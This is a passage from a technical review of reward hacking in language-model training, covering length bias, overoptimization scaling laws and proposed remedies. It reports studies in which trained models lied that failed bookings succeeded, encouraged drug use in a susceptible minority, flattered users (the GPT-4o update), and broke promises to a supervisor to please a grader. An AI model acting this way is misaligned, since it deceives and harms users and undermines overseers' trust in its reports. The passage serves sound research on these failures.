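| Selfish | Supervised | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8 |
| Selfish | Fair | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7 |
| Fair | Supervised | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2 |
| Fair | Fair | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0 |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2 |

Training against a selfish partner halved the selfish agent's failures without any change to its reward. Because stubbornness now earned zero points, the agent learned to compromise. Chawla and colleagues consider this agent the best of the six, mainly because it and its partner earned the most points combined. But the agents' own points did not differ significantly, and people were more satisfied with the fair agents and liked them more. The safest conclusion is that either remedy works better than a selfish reward with an agreeable partner.

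### Reactions of real users

Li and colleagues had wanted rewards from people, and Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, inferred them from how users reacted in conversation, without asking for ratings. They put more than 40 chatbots online and recorded 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. Afterwards they computed rewards from the text for positive feeling in the user's messages, the length of the conversation, the number of words the user typed, and laughter, which they measured by counting "ha". They also rewarded replies that asked a question or were close in meaning to the user's message.

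Jaques and colleagues trained on a fixed set of conversations, which suited REINFORCE poorly because it needs new samples from the current model. They instead used Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict the total future reward that would follow each possible next word, and the model favours the words with the highest predictions. The network can greatly overestimate the reward for word sequences that never occurred in the data, and there were no new conversations to correct such errors. They therefore added a KL penalty, as in their earlier work on melodies.

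Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" It could earn the reward for asking questions regardless of what the user did. With the penalty, the chatbot wrote plausible English and became more polite and cheerful.

Ninety crowd workers then talked to the new chatbots and rated them on five scales from 1 to 7. Plain Q-learning scored 11.9 out of 35 in total, and the three versions with a KL penalty scored between 14.0 and 14.7. But the reward did not track quality well. The trained models drew more positive reactions than the pretrained model they had started from, yet people did not rate their quality higher. Among the versions with a penalty, the one with the most reward in its ten best conversations had the lowest total rating.

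Total scores depended somewhat on which reaction was rewarded. Among chatbots trained on a single reward, the one rewarded for positive feeling scored highest, at 15.4. Rewarding conversation length gave 13.6, laughter 13.0 and similarity of meaning 12.4. Many of these scores have overlapping margins of error, about 1.5 points each, so only the larger differences are informative. A chatbot trained on users' explicit up and down votes scored only 13.0, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to how rarely people voted. Infrequent voting is less of a problem for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

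### Simulated users who approve of harmful replies

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when some users give a thumbs-up to replies that harm them. They simulated all the users with other language models, for reasons of cost and ethics. They started from the safety-trained model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and repeatedly fine-tuned it with KTO, a method that learns from separate positive and negative ratings. KTO is not a policy-gradient method, but early tests with another algorithm gave similar results.

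They set up four kinds of conversation. In therapy-like chats, users wanted approval for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them. When users asked for advice about trying something harmful for the first time, it learned to leave out the risks. On political questions, it learned to agree with extreme views. In the fourth, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see the tool, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

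Real users would not all reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users susceptible and gave them a background that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result did not depend on describing these users as gullible.

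An example shows why so few users are enough. Suppose ordinary users give a reward of 1 for honest advice and 0 for encouragement, while the susceptible 2% do the opposite. Giving everyone honest advice earns 0.98 on average, and giving everyone encouragement earns 0.02. A model that can tell the groups apart from the conversation can earn 1.00 by giving each group the response it rewards. This is only 0.02 better than giving everyone honest advice, but it doesn't reduce the reward from the other 98%, so training still favors it.

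The obvious remedies worked only in part:

- **Adding safety data.** The harmful behaviour hardly decreased, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data.
- **Filtering with a judge model.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations that it considered harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

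Filtering may work poorly because the judge lets borderline conversations through. In the therapy and political settings, the model learned to give clearly harmful replies by training on conversations the judge had accepted.

Standard tests also missed much of the problem. Scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark often did not change after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the therapy model's scores but did not make it less harmful. Such benchmarks rarely include the kind of user who triggers the behaviour, so Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training.

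They also asked the trained models to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering, which the models had not done in training. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. This is weak evidence about intentions, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But it suggests that asking a trained model to think first would not have prevented the harm.

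How far this carries over to real users is uncertain. The simulated users rewarded harm more consistently than most people would, and Williams and colleagues call the feedback in the advice task unrealistic. But the 2% result requires only a small minority of such users. Paid raters are harder to target individually because the model usually has no information about them, though it can still learn what raters generally like.

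### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder case reached real users on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed at pleasing users at the expense of honesty or usefulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

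Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. The company also said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

A modest change in weights can reverse which reply training favours, even if each measure is reasonable by itself. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings have a weight of 0.2, the frank reply has the higher combined score, 0.74 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65.

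The checks before release did not stop the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the tests on fixed prompts missed the problem. The instructions for human testers covered tone and style but did not explicitly mention sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because of good results from A/B tests, in which a sample of users tried the new version. The A/B tests measured users' approval of a model trained partly on users' approval, so they were not an independent check.

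This is the best-known case in which a developer has linked sycophancy in a released product to a reward. The only evidence so far is OpenAI's own account. The company describes several changes in the same update and has not published a comparison without the user ratings, so the ratings' share of the effect is unknown.

OpenAI withdrew the update and announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would refine its training and its system prompts, the standing instructions given to the model, to steer it away from sycophancy. It also promised more safeguards for honesty. Williams and colleagues' simulations suggest that an average score on a sycophancy test would not be enough to show that these measures worked, and that OpenAI would also need to check how the model treats the users most likely to reward flattery.

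## Why true quality falls while the proxy reward rises

The same mechanism can cause faults as different as summaries that end in broken sentences, well-formed but wrong answers from search agents, and flattery from chatbots. The proxy reward and true quality mostly agree on ordinary outputs, because people tested the score or trained the reward model on outputs like these. Optimisation searches for the outputs with the highest proxy reward, so it finds both good outputs and ones that the proxy overrates.

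### Lucky errors, unfamiliar outputs and misleading features

The simplest errors are random. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, write the proxy reward as $X + Z$, where $X$ is true quality and $Z$ is an independent error. If both have a normal distribution with mean zero, an output with proxy reward $s$ has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

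Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of true quality and a random error, each with a variance of 1, and a program samples 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. That output's reward averages about 3.5, but its quality averages only about 1.8, so half of the apparent gain is due to error. Sampling more outputs would still raise quality, so random error of this kind makes selection less efficient but doesn't explain why quality falls.

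True quality can fall if the reward model's errors are larger on outputs that the generator rarely produces. The reward model was trained on few such outputs, so its scores for them are very unreliable. Suppose the proxy reward equals true quality for ordinary outputs, whose quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One output in 1,000 is unusual, with a true quality of −2 but a proxy reward of 5. The table shows the result of keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ samples.

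| $n$ | Chance that a strange output wins | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.74 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.35 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 5.00 | −2.00 |

When only a few outputs are sampled, strange ones that receive too high a reward rarely appear, and picking the output with the highest reward improves quality. Such an output nearly always appears among thousands of samples, and it is picked because it has the highest reward. Reinforcement learning can gradually have the same effect, by making such outputs more probable each time the model samples one.

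A third source of error is that raters reward some features by mistake. If informative answers tend to be long, raters will tend to prefer long answers, and a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Padding then raises the reward without adding information. More comparisons from the same raters won't correct this if those raters also like the padded answers.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, hypothesize that all these failures come from compressing truthfulness, tone, safety and much else into one number. Very different outputs can then get the same score. For example, a checker that looks only at the final answer may give full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated argument. The hypothesis describes the problem better than it predicts which shortcut a model will find.

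### How much of the gain was length?

Length is the easiest such feature to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train seven-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions, and Stack uses upvotes on answers to technical questions. RLCD's preferences are synthetic, because a language model was told to write both the better and the worse replies.

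"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" separated length from other improvements by grouping outputs into 20-token ranges of length and comparing rewards before and after training within each group. A model that had only learned to write more would show no gain within a group. The study also trained models with a rule that rewarded outputs for being close to a target length, instead of using a reward model. Language models judged the results in place of human raters.

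| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length with learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens, before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins over starting model, length rule | 56% | 59% | 64% |

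On WebGPT, longer answers accounted for 98% of the rise in reward. This estimate is rough because few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and longer answers accounted for 85% of the rise.

Even if the judges also liked long answers, that can't fully explain why the length rule did so well. Picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although those answers were longer than the ones from the model trained on the rule. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive filler would have moved the model far from its starting point, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the rule's win rates fell to 53% and 51%. The comparison therefore doesn't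 prove that people care only about length, but it does show that these reward models added little to a simple length rule.

The training comparisons favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models favoured them strongly. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues measured how confidently a reward model ranked each training pair. It gave the two answers in most pairs nearly equal scores, so it had learned little from those pairs. It was confident mainly on pairs where the longer answer had been preferred, and its confident mistakes were overwhelmingly on pairs where the shorter one had been preferred. Length was easier for the model to learn than most of the other qualities people valued.

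Countermeasures during PPO shortened the outputs but never brought them back to their original length. These included a stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards, a length penalty and leaving long outputs out of the updates. The last two often stopped the reward from rising. Changing the preference data sometimes worked better. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the Stack model's answers shrank to 148 tokens, and judges preferred them to answers from standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the balanced reward model picked the better answer only 52.6% of the time, hardly better than chance. On RLCD, its correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

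Judge models can introduce the same bias. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4 choose between summaries of dialogues, and it chose the longer one 61% of the time, although the aim was concise summaries. PPO then lengthened a seven-billion-parameter model's summaries from 147 to 164 tokens. Their alternative reward model learns to rewrite a rejected answer as the preferred one. It then rewrites each new output, rewarding tokens as long as they match the rewrite and penalizing them where they depart from it. This kept summaries at 145 tokens, and they beat the starting model's 81% of the time, compared with 54% for ordinary PPO. GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the win rates are not an independent check.

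### A large reward model as the true judge

Tracing how quality rises and falls takes far more human judgements than most researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

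They used two methods of optimisation, keeping the best of $n$ samples and PPO without a KL penalty. Distance from the starting model was $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$. For the best of $n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so 1,000 samples correspond to 5.9 nats. With the starting model's true reward set to zero, the two curves were

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

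The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ describes the decline. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the slope of the reinforcement-learning curve is $0.7 - 0.3 \ln d$. True reward therefore peaks at $d = e^{7/3}$, or about 10.3, and falls back to zero at $d = e^{10/3}$, or about 28.

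| $d$ | KL (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.59 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.03 |
| 28.0 | 786 | 0.00 |
| 35 | 1,225 | −2.33 |

The proxy reward keeps rising over the whole range, roughly in proportion to $d$ in Gao and colleagues' runs. Someone who tracked only this reward would see steady progress even as the model became worse than it was at the start.

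With the same constants, true reward under best-of-$n$ sampling would peak at $d = 1.67$, or about 43 samples. In practice the constants differ, and reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than sampling does for the same change in reward, so a safe distance for one method can't be inferred from the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy reward.

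Larger reward models had lower values of $\beta$, and even a small decrease in $\beta$ has a large effect. In the invented example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from a distance of 10.3 to 20.1 and raises its height from 3.1 to 5.0. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the data made a clear difference, but making four passes over the same data had no effect. A larger policy, with six billion parameters, gained less from the training but peaked at almost the same distance. That is mildly reassuring about larger models, but Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes.

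They attribute the gap between the early gains in proxy and true reward to random errors, and the later decline mostly to unfamiliar outputs. This explanation fits the curves, but they did not test it separately.

The design has a weakness: the gold model, whose score was treated as the true reward, was itself a proxy. One example was a riddle that asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of ten samples was "A sponge", the correct answer. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a higher proxy reward and a lower gold score. But the best of 30,000, a definition of a pothole, got 0.55 from the gold model, more than the 0.48 it gave the sponge.

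The experiment therefore leaves out any gap between the gold model's scores and human judgments. The gold model and the proxies also came from the same family, GPT-3, and may share mistakes that comparing them would not reveal. Unlike human labels, the labels had no random noise, and all the main results come from one set of prompts and mostly default PPO settings. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

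### What later work changed

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these over-optimise too. With GPT-4's preferences as the true reward, the formula used for reinforcement learning fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the logarithm in the formula is not firmly established. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but did not stop the decline, and might have worsened it, so length is evidently one of several shortcuts.

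Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of responses suit any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

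$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The data term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of these $2pM$. The expected maximum of $N$ normal values grows like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. With 100,000 comparisons and $p$ = 1%, $N$ is about 2,000 and $\log N$ is about 7.6, so a KL budget above 7.6 nats can't raise the limit. Squaring the number of comparisons, to 10 billion, would raise the highest possible gain by only about 59%.

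Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they took the highest true reward reached with any number of samples up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this reward, a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The data for that proxy therefore support very slow growth but don't settle its exact form. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the larger proxies. The theory also makes the odd assumption that learning about one response gives no information about similar ones, while real reward models depend on generalising. Nobody has yet tested the rule with human preferences or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

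### When does a failure count as reward hacking?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy is guaranteed to be safe. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the expected reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward, and the proxy is unhackable.

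In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner gets a true reward of 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic (true reward 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true reward 2). A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

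This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, every day, earns 1 on both measures. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic every other day earns 0.5 on the two-room proxy but 1.5 in true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that can act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so a policy can trade a little of one outcome for a little of another in any ratio. If the proxy weighs outcomes even slightly differently from the true reward, some trade will raise one reward and lower the other. Language models choose their tokens at random, so practically every reward in use is hackable. This holds even among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

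Any finite list of distinct policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition of unhackability to just two policies, the reference policy and the policy optimal for its repaired reward.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts reversals that training would never reach, such as a robot solving climate change instead of washing the dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from unrelated scores and set a threshold for how low the true reward must fall. As Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) describe its solution in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, the proxy must correlate with the true reward on outputs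 from the reference policy, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. In the invented case with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, over-optimisation begins at $d = 10.3$, but reward hacking by this definition begins only at $d = 28$.

### What an error costs, and what ensembles can remove

Definitions of this kind don't specify how much a given error reduces the true reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived an exact formula for the true reward that the optimal policy under a KL penalty loses when the training reward is a proxy. The loss depends on $e^{\mathcal{N}/\beta}$, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the proxy's error on an output and $\beta$ is again the penalty's weight.

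Adding a fourth output, D, to the example with outputs A, B and C shows how steeply the loss of true reward grows as $\beta$ falls. D has a probability of 0.001 (taken from C) and a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it at 1.5. At $\beta$ = 0.2, D makes up 5% of the optimal policy's outputs, and the true reward is 0.86 instead of the 0.91 that a perfect reward model would give. At $\beta$ = 0.1, D's share is 42% and the true reward is 0.57 instead of 0.99. Halving $\beta$ therefore raises the loss from about 0.05 to about 0.42.

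The formula needs only samples from the original model, so a developer with a trusted but expensive judge could compare several reward models before training on any of them. But a few thousand samples would probably miss a one-in-a-million output, and training with a weak penalty can make even such an output common.

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the true reward of a policy trained on this average converges, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models, to that of a policy trained on the models' expected score. The ensemble approaches a perfect reward if the models' errors are independent and average to zero, but approaches the biased reward if the models share a bias. If each model's error has a variance of 1, and half of that is common to all the models, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6, and no number of models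 can reduce it below 0.5.

Reward models usually share errors because developers fine-tune them from the same base model on the same comparisons. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles of reward models, but they cite Thomas Coste and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, and Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that some reward hacking remained because the models made the same mistakes. An ensemble therefore works well when a single model overrates an output by chance, but poorly when every model has learned a preference for length from the same raters.

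### Refreshing the reward model, stopping early and restraining the update

Training a new reward model on human comparisons of the policy's latest outputs makes those outputs familiar to the model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the true reward ends $\beta d \ln k$ higher than with a single reward model. In the invented case, four stages would raise the reward at $d = 10.3$ from 3.1 to 7.4. This projection assumes that every stage has the same constants and that distances add up, and it must fail for large $k$ because the formula grows without limit. New comparisons still contain the raters' mistakes. Daniel Ziegler's team collected new comparisons throughout training, but its summariser still learned to copy because its raters liked copying.

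Stopping training early saves compute, and Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on true reward as a KL penalty, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. The proxy reward keeps rising after true quality peaks, so someone has to measure true quality during training to know when to stop. The model will also learn any shortcut that raises the reward from the first step, such as writing longer answers on WebGPT, well before true quality peaks.

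Liu, Sun and Zheng try to guard against every true reward that the proxy might plausibly stand for. They assume only that the two have a correlation of $r$ on the reference policy's outputs, and then maximise the true reward in the worst case. Let $g$ be the trained policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's. The true reward then improves by at least

$$r g - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

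standard deviations, where $\chi^2$ is the reference policy's average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^2$, minus 1. With $r = 0.5$ and $g = 1$, the guaranteed change is +0.11 if $\chi^2$ is 1.2, but −0.37 if it is 2, so the second policy might be worse than the reference policy.

The $\chi^2$ divergence penalises raising the probability of rare outputs far more than KL divergence does. Raising one output's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 gives a KL divergence of 2.8 nats but a $\chi^2$ divergence of about 249. The $\chi^2$ divergence also restrains policies that exploit heavy-tailed errors with almost no increase in KL. The guarantee depends on knowing $r$, which nobody can measure without the true reward, and it doesn't cover outputs that the reference policy never writes. Liu, Sun and Zheng report better worst-case rewards than an earlier method in five test environments, but their method directly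 optimises the worst case. They also report higher and steadier average rewards across a range of correlations, which is more informative.

Another kind of remedy leaves the reward unchanged and restricts how the parameters can change. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole that let it earn reward without solving them. They noticed that the main direction of the parameter changes stayed fairly constant in normal training but shifted when the model exploited the loophole. They therefore trained the model for a few supervised steps on clean examples, found the main directions in which its weights moved (the number they kept is the rank), and projected every later gradient onto those directions.

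They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning and with two methods for smoothing training, gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients, and SAM, which searches for parameters where small changes make little difference. The table gives the true reward, measured without the loophole, at its peak and after one and two passes through the data.

| Method | Peak | One pass | Two passes |
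|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Projection was the only method that still worked after two passes, though Deng and colleagues say it delayed the exploit and did not eliminate it. They call the study preliminary, and it covers one model and one loophole they planted themselves. They therefore knew what a clean example looked like. A developer who hasn't yet discovered a loophole might include examples of it in the clean data. Keeping few directions may also stop a model from learning something new and useful.

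The table shows that ordinary training reached 0.505 before it collapsed, so early stopping at that point would have achieved most of what the best projection did. But knowing when to stop requires a test without the loophole, while the projection needs only some clean examples at the start.

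## What else the reward teaches the model

The loophole in Deng and colleagues' experiment ruined the model's work on the problems that contained it. Training on a flawed reward could also change what a model does elsewhere. The model might repeat the trick wherever a similar opening appears. It might learn more generally to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Or it might start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging code or lying about its goals. Researchers have evidence for all of these changes, but it is much stronger for some than for others.

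### Repeating a rewarded trick

A model that happens to find a trick that raises its reward during reinforcement learning will use it more often. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested this with four games that each contained an unannounced loophole. In one game the model could tamper with its reward, and in another it evaluated its own work. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

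Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used older and simpler games, the AI Safety Gridworlds that Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017. An agent moves around a small grid and collects an observed reward, while a hidden score records whether it did what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao turned the grids into text so that language models could play. Their prompt gave the grid and the possible moves but not the goal. The table shows some average scores from before the models had any training on the games.

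| Game | Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

These gaps are easy to over-interpret. In Absent Supervisor, a supervisor is present about half the time and deducts 30 points if the agent takes a forbidden shortcut. The hidden score includes this deduction even when the supervisor is absent. A model that always took the shortcut would therefore show a gap of about 15, and GPT-5-mini's gap is 14.7. The models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present, so they probably didn't know the rule.

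In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off one rewarded tile instead of sailing round the course. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed its laps and got both a higher observed reward and a higher hidden score, so looping was a poor strategy even for earning the observed reward. A good hidden score can also be misleading. Qwen did well in Safe Interruptibility, which penalises agents for avoiding shutdown, because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect.

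Telling another Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score in Boat Race from −9.1 to 22.0. Çağatan and Zhao stress that this was still well below 48.4. But the increase closed more than half of the gap, so missing instructions explain a good part of the failure.

Çağatan and Zhao's training results are more informative. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. That reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration. In their account, the models were competent enough to find a locally rewarding strategy at once, and settled on it before trying the safer one. Entropy regularisation, prompts to explore and finer credit assignment did not solve the problem. However, the models trained and played in the same kind of game, so the results are little evidence of what such a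 model would do elsewhere.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Showing that a model is reward-seeking is harder than showing that it repeats a trick. A model can learn from a reward without representing it, as Ranzato and colleagues' headline-writing model did when it raised its ROUGE-2 score. A reward-seeking model represents its grader and acts on its predictions of what the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model write the same outputs, so nobody can tell them apart by reading those outputs.

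*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model believes. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents such as memos, blog posts and manuals. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic code grader gave higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users preferred explicit loops. The other copy's documents reversed this. Both copies then wrote code. A model that follows its grader should use more comprehensions if it believes the grader scores them higher.

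The documents described only what each party liked, never how AI models behaved, so the model had no example to imitate. They also had to give two parties opposing preferences. In early tests with a single party, models assumed that the others shared its preference, so a switch to comprehensions could have been an attempt to please users.

Let $R_1$ be the share of outputs with a certain feature when the grader likes it and the other party doesn't, and let $R_2$ be the share when the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

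$$\Delta = \text{logit}(R_1) - \text{logit}(R_2), \qquad \text{logit}(R) = \log\frac{R}{1-R}$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Shares of 60% and 30% give a value of 1.25.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right party every time on short Python tasks. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which still slightly favored the grader. The original model had also favored the grader, and this version had learned its new preference least well of the three.

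### Four checkpoints of o3

The researchers then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, all from one reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. The documents covered comprehensions, quotation marks and error handling, which are neutral points of style. The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European Union laws. Covering every pairing in both directions took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

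Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more strongly at the end of the run than at the start, regardless of which other party was in conflict with it in the documents. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents or more deferential in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on the short Python tasks and on a test about promises, but smaller and partly uncertain on two of the other main sets.

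A further experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

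| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

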